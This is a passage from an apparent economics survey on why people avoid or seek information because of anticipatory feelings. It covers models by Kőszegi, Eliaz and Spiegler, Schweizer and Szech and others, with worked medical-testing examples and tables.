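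This kind of anxiety can therefore keep patients away only when the news might be serious, whereas in an ordinary cost-benefit calculation serious symptoms are the best reason to go. Kőszegi imagines a woman who is too frightened to see a doctor about a lump in her breast but readily sees one about an equally annoying inflammation. He cites a 1995 report by Caplan that women whose breast symptoms were getting worse waited longer to seek help than women whose symptoms were steady or fading. This fits the theorem, but waiting longer also gives symptoms more time to get worse. Kőszegi does not present the medical findings as support for his specific predictions.

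The theorem covers patients who have little left to learn. A frightened patient facing a large uncertainty may still refuse a small hint. If she always accepted such hints, she would eventually know everything. A hint is less useful than its size suggests, because it may point to the wrong treatment.

The same reasoning makes the effect of health education hard to predict. If education helps patients partly diagnose themselves, they have less to learn from a visit and may be more willing to go. But if it helps them understand more of what the doctor finds, they learn more from a visit, and some may stay away.

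### The best doctor or none

Kőszegi proved that, under certain assumptions, an anxious patient in his model goes either to the best doctor she can find or to none. Such a patient might instead prefer a bad doctor, who would tell her less, but Kőszegi thought it unlikely that people willingly choose bad doctors when good ones cost the same. He considered a model questionable if it predicted that they do.

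The theorem assumes that s follows a normal distribution and that each doctor observes it with normally distributed noise. The loss from a wrong treatment is proportional to its distance from the right one, and utility is exponential:

u(H) = −e^(−rH)

Here H is expected health and r measures the patient's aversion to information. The minus sign is missing from the published theorem. Without it, utility would fall as health improved, and the proof would not work.

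With this utility function, the anxiety caused by a diagnosis is equivalent to losing r/2 points of expected health for each unit of variance that the diagnosis removes. Suppose that s has a standard deviation of 20 (a variance of 400), that each point of distance between the treatment and the diagnosis reduces health by one point, and that r is 0.05.

| | Gain from better treatment | Cost in anxiety | Net |
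|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor who removes half the variance | 4.7 | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| Doctor who removes all of it | 16.0 | 10.0 | +6.0 |

She would stay at home if only the first doctor were available, but she would see the second. Each unit of variance removed adds the same amount of anxiety but improves her treatment by more than the last, so if any doctor is worth seeing, a better one is worth even more. Kőszegi's intuition is that moving from one doctor to a slightly better one brings only a little more news, which she will accept. If r were 0.1, her loss from anxiety would double and she would see neither doctor.

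He notes that the conclusion can fail if her aversion to information varies with her beliefs, or if precision matters more in some ranges than in others. It also fails for the patient with two possible causes and square-root utility. The table shows what she would get from tests of different accuracy, where 50 percent accuracy is the same as no test.

| Accuracy | 50% | 67% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
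| Expected utility | 7.42 | 7.47 | 7.44 | 7.37 | 7.24 |

The patient refuses the perfect test but would take one that is 80 percent accurate. Blackwell's result rules out this preference for patients with standard utility. Since she has two possible treatments, her expected health rises in proportion to the test's accuracy above 50 percent, while her fear grows roughly with the square of that margin. A moderately accurate test therefore gives her much of the medical benefit of a perfect one with a small part of the fear.

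### When partial information is best

Barigozzi and Levaggi (2008), in *Emotional Decision-Makers and Anomalous Attitudes towards Information*, looked for the general conditions under which an anxious person wants some information but not all of it. Their agent faces two equally likely outcomes and can choose a free signal of any accuracy between 50 and 100 percent. The agent then chooses an action and loses the square of the distance between that action and the true outcome.

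They find that partial information can be best only when the two outcomes are less than 1 apart, so that mistakes do fairly little harm, and when aversion to information is moderate. With weaker aversion the agent wants to know everything, and with stronger aversion it chooses either full information or none. When the outcomes are further apart, mistakes do so much harm that the last steps towards full accuracy are always worth taking, even for someone who has just received bad news.

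In one example, the outcomes are 0.55 and 0.023 and u is a power function with a relative aversion to information of 0.42. The best signal is then about 80 percent accurate, and the agent would rather have no information than full information. When the aversion falls to 0.40, the best signal is about 91 percent accurate, and the agent prefers full information to none. The example shows that a preference for partial information is possible, but at 0.42 the best signal is worth only as much as a 0.2 percent increase in what the agent expects without any signal.

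The squared loss also undermines Kőszegi's result about small news. When a slightly wrong treatment does almost no harm, the medical benefit of small news shrinks as fast as the fear does. In the smallest version of the patient's problem, where her health will be 70 or 50, the wrong treatment took away 2.5 points, a quarter of the original 10. Under a squared loss it would take away only a sixteenth, or 0.625. Going untested would then be worth 7.73 and the test 7.72, so she would refuse even small news.

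Barigozzi and Levaggi think both kinds of loss occur in practice. A squared loss seems natural for a drug dose, because a dose close to the right one usually works nearly as well, but less natural for the choice of whether to operate. The claim that anxiety keeps patients away only in serious cases therefore depends on the kind of decision they face.

In an earlier survey, *New Developments in Physician Agency*, Barigozzi and Levaggi (2005) suggested that anxious people might look up their symptoms on the internet because they want partial information. A search is much less informative than a visit to a doctor, but it may still help someone make a better choice.

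### A precise good result and a vague bad one

Barigozzi and Levaggi's signals are equally reliable in both directions. Schweizer and Szech (2018), in *Optimal Revelation of Life-Changing Information*, let the test take any form and looked for the one the patient would like best. Their main example is Huntington's disease, an incurable genetic disorder that usually appears around age 40. The child of one affected parent has a 50 percent chance of inheriting it, and a genetic test can show almost perfectly whether the child has done so. The result cannot prevent the disease, but it can help people make decisions about careers, savings and where to live.

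The patient believes she is free of the disease with probability b. Her utility at that belief, V(b), combines the value of anticipation with the cost of planning for an uncertain future. Anticipation makes V concave and planning makes it convex, so V may be concave at some beliefs and convex at others. A test with two results moves her from her prior to one of two posteriors. Her expected utility with the test is the height, at the prior, of the straight line joining the points on the graph of V at those posteriors. The best test is the one whose line is highest at the prior, and Schweizer and Szech show that adding a third result would never improve on it.

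Suppose that anticipation is worth 9√b. The patient also chooses a life plan between 0, which suits someone who will become ill, and 1, which suits someone who will not. A plan costs her four times the square of its distance from the truth. Her best plan is b itself, with an expected cost of 4b(1 − b), so

V(b) = 9√b − 4b(1 − b)

Her prior is 50 percent.

| Test | Chance of being free of the disease after a bad result | After a good result | Value |
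|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.36 |
| Precise test | 0% | 100% | 4.50 |
| Blood mixed with that of another person at 50 percent risk | 33% | 100% | 5.48 |
| Best test | 25% | 100% | 5.50 |

The best test gives a good result to two-thirds of the people who are free of the disease and to nobody who has it. A good result therefore rules out the disease, while a bad one leaves a 25 percent chance of not having it. Schweizer and Szech prove that the best test has this form whenever V is concave at pessimistic beliefs and convex at optimistic ones, unless the patient wants either no information or all of it. The condition holds when losing the last bit of hope hurts most and the need to plan matters more to people who are already fairly optimistic. If the weights on anticipation and planning were equal, instead of 9 and 4, a bad result would leave only about a 9 percent chance of not having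 the disease.

With these numbers, a patient who starts with a 25 percent chance or less of being free of the disease wants no test, while one who starts with a higher chance wants a vague test. Schweizer and Szech present this as a partial answer to Kfir Eliaz and Ran Spiegler, who had argued that anticipatory utility cannot explain why people with better prospects are more eager to learn.

A laboratory could produce a vague bad result by mixing two people's blood. If the mixture contains no trace of the mutation, neither person has it; otherwise at least one of them does, but neither knows who. Blood banks already screen pooled donations this way to save money. But if the other person later takes a precise test and turns out to be healthy, the patient can infer that she has the mutation. Schweizer and Szech also suggest randomizing the result by computer, which avoids this problem. They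 would keep the precise test and offer vague ones beside it, such as tests that give a good result to a quarter, a half or three-quarters of healthy people.

They also reach the same design with an argument that does not require the information to have any practical use. Psychologists have found that people tend to treat the step from 90 to 100 percent as larger than the step from 50 to 60. Someone who feels probabilities this way gains a great deal from certain good news and loses less from bad news that leaves them unsure. But a different test is best for the patient with two treatments and square-root utility. It is about 67 percent accurate in both directions, so neither result is certain.

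### What a caring doctor should disclose

A vague test can protect the patient because nobody learns the precise answer. A doctor who already knows that answer has a harder problem, even if they care only about the patient's welfare. Caplin and Leahy (2004) studied this problem in *The supply of information by a concerned expert*, for information the patient cannot act on.

In their model, a patient is waiting for an operation that is either low-risk or high-risk. She can show the doctor whether she is the kind of person who wants to know, and the doctor then decides whether to tell her. The doctor can prove which operation it is, but cannot promise in advance to stay silent. Barigozzi and Levaggi give the utility of a patient who would rather not know as

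a·p − b(p − ½)² + p·U2

Here p is the probability she assigns to the low-risk operation, initially one half, and U2 is the value of a good outcome. The first term is the pleasure of hope, and the second makes uncertainty comforting. For a patient who wants to know, the second term has the opposite sign.

In equilibrium, the doctor tells patients everything, including those who would rather not know. Take one of these patients, suppose that a and b are both 1, and leave out the final term, since telling her does not change the outcome of the operation. She gets 0.5 if she learns nothing, 0.75 if she gets good news and −0.25 if she gets bad news. Always telling her gives her 0.25 on average, so she would be better off if the doctor never told her anything. But a doctor who sees that the operation is low-risk can raise her utility from 0.5 to 0.75 by saying so. Once she expects this, she takes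 silence as bad news and feels as she would if the doctor had told her.

With this utility function, the doctor has a reason to speak only if a is greater than half of b. We cannot tell from the patient's choices between tests whether it is, because a and U2 both multiply p and therefore affect her choices only through their sum. This is an example of Caplin and Leahy's more general conclusion that a utility function inferred from choices in the standard way cannot determine how much an expert should disclose.

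Kőszegi returned to the subject in *Emotional Agency* (2006) and showed that the doctor discloses everything only if the patient is certain that the doctor knows her prognosis. If the doctor may not know it yet, she can't tell whether silence means bad news, so silence can protect her feelings. Suppose her future health is equally likely to be anywhere on a scale from 0 to 1, she feels better in proportion to the health she expects, and there is a 90 percent chance that the doctor knows what it will be. A doctor who knows then hides roughly the worst quarter of possible results and reveals the rest. When the patient also has to choose a treatment, the doctor may hide moderately bad news but reveal very bad news, because the wrong treatment would do too much harm in that case.

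Kőszegi also considered a doctor who cannot prove anything and can only recommend a treatment. If aggressive treatment suits cancer patients who have a reasonable hope of survival, a kind doctor will also recommend it to some patients without that hope, to keep up their spirits. Patients foresee this, so the recommendation reassures them less, and some of them get the wrong treatment. On average, patients feel worse than if the doctor always gave the medically correct advice.

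The doctor could avoid these problems by committing to a disclosure policy in advance. In *Disclosure to a Psychological Audience*, Lipnowski and Mathevet (2018) show that a well-meaning expert who can commit this way need only recommend an action when the listener dislikes information but has a use for it. The patient learns which treatment to take, and learns only as much about the diagnosis as the recommendation implies.

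Commitment also matters when the doctor cares only about the patient's health and the patient is free to refuse the test. In *Information Greenhouse* (Chen 2024), such a doctor decides what to reveal about how the disease would progress untreated. The doctor should warn the patient before the test if a frightening prognosis would lead him to take it. If it would make him avoid the test, the doctor may do better to promise that a bad result will come with some reassurance. The promise has to be binding, because after a positive test the doctor would rather frighten the patient into accepting treatment.

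## What utility from beliefs cannot explain, and the proposed repairs

Kőszegi's patient refuses a test given one particular prior belief. But people's interest in news also seems to depend on what they already believe and what they hope is true. Eliaz and Spiegler (2006) proved in *Can anticipatory feelings explain anomalous choices of information sources?* that utility from beliefs often cannot account for such patterns if the agent is Bayesian.

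Eliaz and Spiegler asked whether a single utility function u(z), which depends only on the posterior z, could produce an agent's choices among signals at every possible prior. This function can include the benefit of acting on the news, because the best act at each posterior also depends only on z. Their results therefore cover patients who can use a test result as well as those who can't.

### Opposite hopes, identical choices

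Akerlof and Dickens suggested that people select "sources of information likely to confirm 'desired' beliefs". If so, people who hope for opposite things should choose different sources.

Suppose a supporter and an opponent of a new policy both think the policy is as likely to work as to fail, and let z be the probability that it works. The supporter's utility is u = 2z − z², which rises with z. The opponent's is v = −2z − z², which falls with z.

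| | Sure it fails | Unsure (z = 0.5) | Sure it works | Average after full information | Loss from full information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Opponent | 0 | −1.25 | −3 | −1.50 | 0.25 |

Both people would rather not know, and by the same amount. Each would lose 0.09 from a report that is 80 percent accurate. For both, the loss from any signal is the variance of the posteriors it produces, so they rank all signals the same way from every prior.

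The two functions differ only by a linear term, since v = u − 4z. By the law of iterated expectations, the average of z after any signal is the prior, so this term contributes the same amount under every signal. Eliaz and Spiegler's first proposition shows that, for any number of states, adding a linear function of the probabilities to u never changes a choice between signals. These choices depend on how u curves and do not reveal which state the agent hopes for.

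Eliaz and Spiegler give the example of a patient who may face either a short life of good quality or a long life of poor quality. In this model, her choice of tests reveals nothing about which she would prefer. Similarly, Caplin and Leahy's doctor could not tell from a patient's choices between tests how much she enjoyed hope.

Other choices could reveal the patient's preference between the states. If she would pay for a treatment that makes the longer life more likely, she evidently prefers the longer life. The proposition therefore leaves that preference meaningful, but it removes the connection between the preference and her choice of sources, which Akerlof and Dickens had wanted to explain.

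### Wanting to know only when the news is probably good

A patient might want to know everything when she is nearly sure she is healthy, but avoid accurate tests when she is nearly sure she is ill. Eliaz and Spiegler's second proposition rules out this pattern.

Let z now be the probability that she is healthy. By the first proposition, subtracting a linear function from u doesn't change her choices, so we can make u equal zero at z = 0 and z = 1. A perfect test always takes her to one of these two points, so her expected utility from taking it is zero whatever her prior.

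If she likes the perfect test at least as much as any other signal when she is nearly sure that she is healthy, she must also do so when she is nearly sure that she is ill. One alternative to the perfect test is a test whose good result proves that she is healthy and whose bad result lowers her belief to x. The good result is worth zero, so she would prefer this test to the perfect one if u(x) were positive. She does not prefer it, so u(x) is not positive. Such a test exists for every x below her prior, and the prior can be as close to 1 as we like, so u is not positive anywhere. Therefore, whatever her prior, no signal is worth more than zero to her, which is the value of the perfect test.

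The same argument excludes a manager who wants full advice when he is already confident and avoids it when he is unsure.

The proposition compares full information with every other signal, so a patient can still switch between preferring a perfect test to no test and the reverse. Chen shows this with a utility function that is concave at pessimistic beliefs and convex at optimistic ones. A simple function with this shape is u(z) = 2z − 3z² + 2z³. In the table, a good result on the vague test proves the patient is healthy, and a bad result leaves a 25 percent chance that she is.

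| Prior chance of being healthy | No test | Perfect test | Vague test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.344 | 0.250 | – |
| 75% | 0.656 | 0.750 | 0.781 |
| 99% | 0.980 | 0.990 | 0.991 |

She prefers no test to the perfect one when she is 25 percent sure that she is healthy, and the perfect test to none when she is 75 percent sure. But the perfect test is never her favourite, even when she is 99 percent sure. The reversal is possible because preferring full information to none does not imply preferring it to every other option. Chen instead attributes this possibility to having only two outcomes, but Eliaz and Spiegler's proof also covers the case of two states.

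The preferences of Schweizer and Szech's patient, who wanted either no test or a vague one depending on her prior, are also consistent with the proposition, because the perfect test is the worst signal for her at every prior.

### A taste for flattering sources

In another of Eliaz and Spiegler's examples, a doctoral student chooses an adviser who will judge her thesis. An objective adviser always tells the truth. A lenient one praises every good thesis and occasionally a bad one, while a tough one criticizes every bad thesis and occasionally a good one. Suppose that the student thinks her thesis is 60 percent likely to be good, that the lenient adviser praises one in ten bad theses, and that the tough adviser criticizes one in ten good ones.

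| Adviser | Chance of praise | Belief after praise | Belief after criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| Lenient | 64% | 94% | 0% |
| Tough | 54% | 100% | 13% |

A student who wants to think well of her work cannot raise her average belief by choosing a kinder adviser, although she might be expected to prefer the lenient adviser to the objective one and the objective one to the tough one. The lenient adviser gives praise more often, which makes it less convincing. By the law of iterated expectations, her average belief is 60 percent with any of the three.

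Her preference might still come from the curvature of u, but Eliaz and Spiegler's third proposition shows that it could not hold at every prior above one half. If u is again zero at both ends, the objective adviser is worth zero. If she prefers lenient advisers who misjudge no more than one bad thesis in ten to the objective one, then u must be positive at every belief between 94 and 100 percent, because their praise can raise her belief to any of these levels. But if she starts out 99.5 percent sure her thesis is good, criticism from the tough adviser lowers her belief only to about 95 percent, where u is positive, so she must prefer the tough adviser to the objective one.

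The model allows a reader with a prior of 60 percent to prefer the newspaper that leans towards her own politics, because u can be positive at beliefs near 94 percent and negative at beliefs near 13 percent. It cannot explain a reader who always chooses that newspaper, however confident she already is.

None of this affects the basic explanation of why people avoid information. If u is concave, the agent prefers less information to more whatever the prior, as the supporter and the opponent do. Kőszegi's results and Caplin and Leahy's results about the doctor also hold, because they concern a patient with a fixed prior.

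Eliaz and Spiegler considered three ways to change the model. One was to give up expected utility over beliefs, but they doubted that anyone could find a convincing replacement axiom. Another was to let utility depend on the prior as well as the posterior. They objected that today's prior is yesterday's posterior, so it is unclear how far back to go. They also objected that no choice could reveal how someone compares the same posterior reached from two different priors. They preferred the third option, giving up Bayesian updating. Most later models have nevertheless used some form of the second approach.

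### Utility from changes in beliefs

Kőszegi and Rabin (2009), in *Reference-Dependent Consumption Plans*, assume that people react to changes in their beliefs, and that bad news hurts more than equally good news pleases. Kőszegi and Rabin avoid the problem of where to stop by assuming that people compare each period's beliefs only with those of the period before.

In their model, the person compares the worst percentile of what she now expects with the worst percentile of what she expected before, then does the same for the second-worst, and so on. If she will either win a prize worth 1 or get nothing, this reduces to the change in her probability of winning. A rise in that probability has a weight of 1 and a fall has a weight of λ, where λ is greater than 1.

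Suppose λ is 2 and the chance of winning is one half. If she learns the result all at once, her probability of winning either rises by 0.5, which adds 0.5 to her utility, or falls by 0.5, which subtracts 1. On average she loses 0.25.

Now suppose that she first receives a signal that is 75 percent accurate, so that her probability moves to 3/4 or 1/4. The average loss from this step is 0.125. If she is at 3/4, she then has a three-in-four chance of gaining 0.25 and a one-in-four chance of losing 0.75, which counts as 1.5, for an average loss of 0.1875. The average loss from 1/4 is the same. The total average loss is 0.3125, because the second step sometimes reverses the hope or disappointment that the first step caused.

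News may hurt less when the outcome is still far away. Kőszegi and Rabin therefore multiply the effect of early news by a weight γ between 0 and 1. The table shows her average loss.

| How she learns the result | γ = 1 | γ = 0.8 | γ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at the end | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| All early | 0.250 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| 75 percent signal early, the rest at the end | 0.313 | 0.288 | 0.238 |

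She never prefers late news to early news if she learns everything at once, and she accepts the partial signal only when γ is below 0.5. Kőszegi and Rabin prove more generally that combining two pieces of news into one always makes her better off if neither is delayed.

In the original model, someone who is indifferent between learning everything early and learning everything late, whatever her prior, must have a linear u, so she cannot dislike partial news either. The model therefore cannot produce the preferences of Kőszegi and Rabin's agent with γ = 1, who is indifferent to the timing of complete news but dislikes getting it in pieces.

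The two models also rank signals differently. The patient with two treatments and square-root utility likes moderately accurate tests best. For the agent with γ = 1, a signal that is exactly 75 percent accurate is the worst, because it moves her beliefs a good deal and still leaves plenty of room for a later reversal.

The two models also differ on small news. Kőszegi's anxious patient would accept news that was small enough, unless she was at a kink in her utility function. Kőszegi and Rabin's agent always has a kink at her current beliefs, so small changes in those beliefs hurt her as much, relative to their size, as large ones. A 51 percent accurate signal lowers her utility by 0.005γ when it arrives and reduces her later loss by only 0.0001, so she should refuse it unless γ is below 0.02.

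This model does not solve the problems that Eliaz and Spiegler raised. By the law of iterated expectations, a person's chance of winning rises and falls by equal amounts on average, so her expected loss of utility depends only on how much that chance moves in total. Someone who hoped to lose would therefore choose the same signals as someone who hoped to win. Complete early news is also at least as good as any alternative, whatever her prior, so the model cannot describe a patient who wants to know only when she is optimistic.

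### Hope along the way

Gul, Natenzon and colleagues (2024), in *The Thrill of Gradual Learning*, propose that people give extra weight to the best and worst moments on the way to an outcome. In their example, a person chooses one of three closed boxes. She can open her own box first and learn the result immediately, or open the other two first, a minute apart.

If only one box contains a prize, opening the boxes gradually can bring partial good news or decisive bad news. An empty first box raises her chance of winning from 1/3 to 1/2, while a prize in the first box means that she has lost. If two boxes contain prizes, the news can be decisive if good but only partial if bad. An empty first box means that she has won, and a prize in it lowers her chance from 2/3 to 1/2.

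In an experiment by Gul and colleagues, most of the people with a strict preference chose gradual opening when there was one prize and immediate opening when there were two. Kreps and Porteus's model implies that a person with a strict preference makes the same choice in both cases. In each case, gradual opening gives her a two-thirds chance of spending a minute believing that her chance of winning is 1/2, when immediate opening would have moved that belief to 0 or 1 with equal probability. Her choice therefore depends only on the curvature of Φ, which is the same however many prizes there are. Theories in which people enjoy suspense or surprise for its own sake also imply the same choice in both cases, because they treat a rise and an equal fall in the chance of winning alike.

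In their model, the value of a sequence of beliefs α1, …, αN is

w = [(1 − θh − θl)/N] · Σ v(αt) + θh · v(highest αt) + θl · v(lowest αt)

Here αt is the chance of winning at time t. The function v determines whether the person likes early news, and θh and θl are the extra weights on the peak and the trough. The next table lists the peak and trough for each of three equally likely cases.

| | Peaks | Troughs |
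|---|---|---|
| One prize, immediate | 1, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 0, 0 |
| One prize, gradual | 1, 1/2, 1/3 | 1/3, 0, 0 |
| Two prizes, immediate | 1, 1, 2/3 | 2/3, 2/3, 0 |
| Two prizes, gradual | 1, 1, 2/3 | 2/3, 1/2, 0 |

With one prize, gradual opening improves the peaks and leaves the troughs unchanged. Someone who enjoys having come close, even when she loses, will choose it if θh is large enough. With two prizes, gradual opening leaves the peaks unchanged and makes one trough worse. If v is linear, then with one prize she prefers gradual opening exactly when θh is positive, and with two prizes she prefers immediate opening exactly when θl is positive.

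The two problems are the same except that winning and losing are swapped. A person who chooses differently in them reveals which outcome she is hoping for, which no choice between signals could do in the original model.

A variant of Kőszegi and Rabin's theory also produces both choices. They mention that a person might compare the average outcome she expects now with the average she expected before, instead of comparing percentiles. Suppose also that the effect of a change grows less than proportionally with its size, so that a rise of x in her chance of winning adds x − x²/2 to her utility and a fall of x lowers her utility by twice that. With one prize, she loses 0.208 on average from gradual opening and 0.222 from immediate opening, so she prefers gradual opening. With two prizes, she loses 0.236 and 0.111, so she prefers immediate opening. Splitting news into pieces increases both the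 pleasure of good news and the pain of bad news. The box choices alone therefore cannot show whether people care about peaks or about the size of each change.

### What news does to attention

A person can have a belief without thinking about it. *The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information* (Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2021) uses a framework that Golman and Loewenstein published in 2018, in which a belief affects utility only to the extent that the person pays attention to it. News changes the belief and also draws attention to it.

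They divide the demand for an answer into three parts. The first is its instrumental value. The second is curiosity, the gain from reducing uncertainty about a question already on one's mind. The third, which they call motivated attention, is the gain or loss from thinking more about the answer once one has it. The person is a Bayesian who maximizes expected utility, but her utility depends on her prior because a surprising answer attracts more attention.

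In a simplified version, an employee has received a performance report that she cannot act on, and two ratings are equally likely. Her utility is the expected value of her rating minus her uncertainty in bits, with the difference multiplied by her attention to the question. Her attention is 1 before she reads the report and 2 afterwards.

| Possible ratings | Curiosity | Motivated attention | Total |
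|---|---|---|---|
| Worth 3 or 2 | +1 | +2.5 | +3.5 |
| Worth −2 or −3 | +1 | −2.5 | −1.5 |

She wants to read the first report and avoid the second, although the probabilities and the gap between the ratings are the same. In the original model, subtracting 5 from the value of every belief could not change any choice between signals. Here it changes her choice, because reading the report makes her think about her rating more.

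Golman and colleagues present this as an answer to Eliaz and Spiegler. They write that in many earlier models, a person who avoids information when expecting bad outcomes must also avoid it when expecting good ones. Their claim is slightly too strong, as the patient with the cubic utility function shows. But none of those models lets someone avoid a subject just because it is unpleasant to think about.

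Attention may also explain the patient who wants to know only when she is nearly sure she is healthy, depending on how attention responds to news. Suppose that health is worth 3 to her and illness −3, and that her attention starts at 1. If any answer adds 1 to her attention, a perfect test is worth about +2.9 when she is 90 percent sure she is healthy and −1.9 when she is 90 percent sure she is ill. Eliaz and Spiegler's second proposition excludes this pattern.

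Golman and colleagues, however, assume that attention grows with surprise, which they measure by how far the answer moves her beliefs. If her attention rises by exactly this amount, in bits, the test is worth −0.1 when she is confident of health and +1.1 when she is confident of illness. The pattern reverses because an unexpected diagnosis would occupy her thoughts far more than a reassurance she had expected. The theory's prediction is therefore clear when all the possible answers become better or worse, but less clear when only their probabilities change.

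Golman and colleagues' theory also makes predictions about curiosity that do not depend on probabilities. They imagine two football games that have gone into overtime, with each side equally likely to win. Theories based only on beliefs imply equal interest in the two results. Golman and colleagues predict that a viewer who has watched one game from the start and only just tuned in to the other will be more curious about the first. More generally, they predict that people want an answer more when the question is important or fresh in their minds, even if they do not care what the answer is, as with a riddle. Their own experiments support these predictions.

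### Giving up Bayesian updating

Eliaz and Spiegler illustrated their preferred solution with an agent who treats every signal as perfect. Praise from any adviser would then make the student with a 60 percent prior certain that her thesis was good, and any criticism would make her certain that it was bad. If she values certainty that it is good at 1 and certainty that it is bad at 0, the lenient adviser is worth 0.64 to her, the objective one 0.60 and the tough one 0.54. She prefers the lenient adviser at every prior because he praises more often and she finds his praise just as convincing.

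Her choices also reveal her utility from beliefs. If she is indifferent between hearing nothing and hearing an adviser who will praise her with probability 0.7, her utility from believing that her thesis is 60 percent likely to be good must be 0.7. Eliaz and Spiegler acknowledged that critics might object to combining two unusual assumptions, but thought that people who care about their beliefs probably also form them in a biased way. The best-known example of this approach is Brunnermeier and Parker's optimal expectations model, in which people are more optimistic than the evidence warrants.

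In *News Media as Suppliers of Narratives (and Information)* (2024), Eliaz and Spiegler themselves study a media outlet that gives a consumer both news and a way of interpreting it, and that tries to maximize the consumer's anticipatory utility. In some cases the outlet's best strategy is to combine biased news with a false causal story that leaves out the role of economic conditions in the success of investments. Like the lenient adviser, the outlet always reports good conditions when they are good, and sometimes when they are bad. The consumer then enjoys more anticipatory utility than one with correct expectations could. The outlet needs both the false story and the bias, because with perfectly accurate news the omission would not lead to any false beliefs.

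*On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds* (2025) describes an agent that weighs the pleasantness of a belief against the mental effort of adopting it, which grows with the belief's distance from the agent's prior. The agent chooses between evidence for what it wants to believe and evidence against it. It always chooses the supporting evidence if that would also require the smaller change of mind. If the supporting evidence would require a much larger change, an agent that finds revision effortful enough may choose the opposing evidence. The agent's utility from beliefs is linear, so a Bayesian version of it would have no preference between signals. But the agent also knows in advance which way each piece of evidence points, and a Bayesian who knew that would already have updated on it. The model is therefore closer to describing how people choose which arguments to reread than how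 they choose which tests to take.

*Subjective functions* (2025) proposes that an agent avoids information when it overestimates its prospects and seeks information when it underestimates them. The agent judges a course of action by its expected prediction error, which is how much better or worse than its own estimates things will turn out on average. If its estimates are too high, the truth would tend to disappoint it, so it avoids finding out. The paper hypothesizes that pigeons chose a random option over one that gave them twice as much reward because they had underestimated the reward. For a Bayesian with correct priors, the expected error is always zero by the law of iterated expectations, so it would have no reason of this kind to seek or avoid information.

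## Why an information-averse agent can be dynamically consistent

An agent may turn down free and useful information to avoid choices it would otherwise make later. Ye's agent with risk-weighted utility refuses information because it foresees that the information would make it switch to a lottery it currently likes less. The patient with square-root utility refuses the test for a different reason, since everything she does later matches what she would have planned at the start.

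### The patient keeps to her plan

An agent's plan specifies whether she takes the test and which treatment she chooses after each result. Her utility is the square root of the future health she expects while she waits.

| Plan | Expected health | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the test and choose either treatment | 55 | 7.42 |
| Take the test and follow the result | 60 | 7.24 |
| Take the test and treat the cause as serious whatever it shows | 55 | 6.98 |
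| Take the test and do the opposite | 50 | 6.32 |

The patient's best plan is to refuse the test. Whether she is consistent also depends on what she would do in situations that this plan avoids. If a nurse blurts out a bad result, the patient chooses the right treatment, as she would have planned to do after that result. This always happens in Kőszegi's model of health anxiety, because the treatment that is best for her health is also best for her anticipatory feelings.

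If the doctor repeats the offer an hour later, she refuses again, because she has learned nothing new and compares the same two numbers. Her answer would change only if the wait were nearly over. Suppose she could take the test at the end of the wait, just before treatment, and her health followed at once. She would then spend the wait expecting health of 60, which is worth 7.75 to her, more than any plan in the table. She would plan from the start to refuse now and accept later, and she would follow that plan because, by then, there would be no waiting left for the test to spoil.

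Dynamic consistency concerns preferences over plans of this kind. Hill (2020) argues in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity* that the contingencies in such a plan should be the ones the agent envisages. Hill writes about agents who are unsure of the probabilities, but the point also applies to the patient. She envisages both hearing bad news and how it would feel, and she has already allowed for those feelings.

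In standard models of choice over time, a time-consistent agent whose attitudes to risk and time are separate must care when it gets news. As Kubler and colleagues point out, economists often want a model to combine time consistency, separate attitudes to risk and time, and indifference to when risk resolves. Standard models cannot have all three at once.

### Telling her apart from someone who distrusts his later self

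*Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device* (Carrillo and Mariotti, 2000) describes an agent that is easily confused with the information-averse agent. This agent has time-inconsistent preferences and is deciding whether to consume something that may harm it later. It can learn for free how harmful the product is, but it may stop learning before it finds out, because it cannot commit to how it will act on the answer.

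For a small example of the same problem, suppose a man will be offered wine at dinner tomorrow. The wine would give him 12 units of pleasure and later 9, 21 or 60 units of harm, each equally likely. He can find out which by taking a free test today. Today he weighs the pleasure and the harm equally, because both are in the future. At the table he will count the later harm at half its size.

| Harm | What he wants today | What he will do if he knows | Value to him today |
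|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Drink | Drink | +3 |
| 21 | Abstain | Drink | −9 |
| 60 | Abstain | Abstain | 0 |

If he skips the test, he expects harm of 30, which he will count as 15 at the table. That is more than 12, so he will abstain and get 0. If he takes the test, he can expect −2, so he refuses it.

We can distinguish him from the patient by letting each of them commit to a later choice in advance. If he can commit to drinking only when the harm is 9, the test is worth +1 to him and he wants it. Good's theorem applies to him again, because he can now carry out any plan he likes, including one that ignores the result. Commitment doesn't help the patient, who would have followed the result anyway, so she still prefers to go without the test. Promising to ignore the result would make things worse, since she could ignore it when choosing a treatment but it would still affect how she feels.

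The other way is to remove the decision. If someone cancels the dinner, the man has no use for the test and no reason to fear it, so he would give up nothing to avoid it. If one treatment works for both of the patient's possible conditions, she has no decision to make either, but she would still give up as much as 7.6 of her expected 60 points of health to avoid hearing which condition she has.

Trimmer, McElreath and colleagues, in *The Zoo of Models of Deliberate Ignorance*, similarly distinguish between preferring not to know something and wanting not to use it. The man would have the same difficulty if someone else were going to use the information. Jakobsen (2017), in *Dynamic (In)Consistency and the Value of Information*, analyses that case, in which one decision maker ranks sources of information and another acts on them. Both maximize expected utility, so the first is reluctant to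 have the information used only because the two disagree.

The tests can be hard to run. Binding has to cover every choice the information could affect, including the choice to learn more, but Carrillo and Mariotti's agent cannot commit to either its consumption or its learning. Someone may also have both motives. For example, a smoker may avoid a lung scan because they dread the result and also because they suspect they would use a clear one as an excuse to keep smoking.

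Dynamic consistency alone therefore doesn't determine an agent's attitude to information. In *Preference for Information and Dynamic Consistency*, Grant, Kajii and Polak worked out the exact conditions under which a dynamically consistent agent always prefers a more informative signal. Anxiety can lead people to seek information or to avoid it. Their example of someone who loves information for its own sake is an anxious person, while Kőszegi's anxious patient avoids it.

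### When anticipation does cause inconsistency

Dread and hope come before the event they are about. If the agent makes its later choice after those feelings have passed, it has no reason to consider them, although its earlier self did. Caplin and Leahy illustrated this with a choice of holiday.

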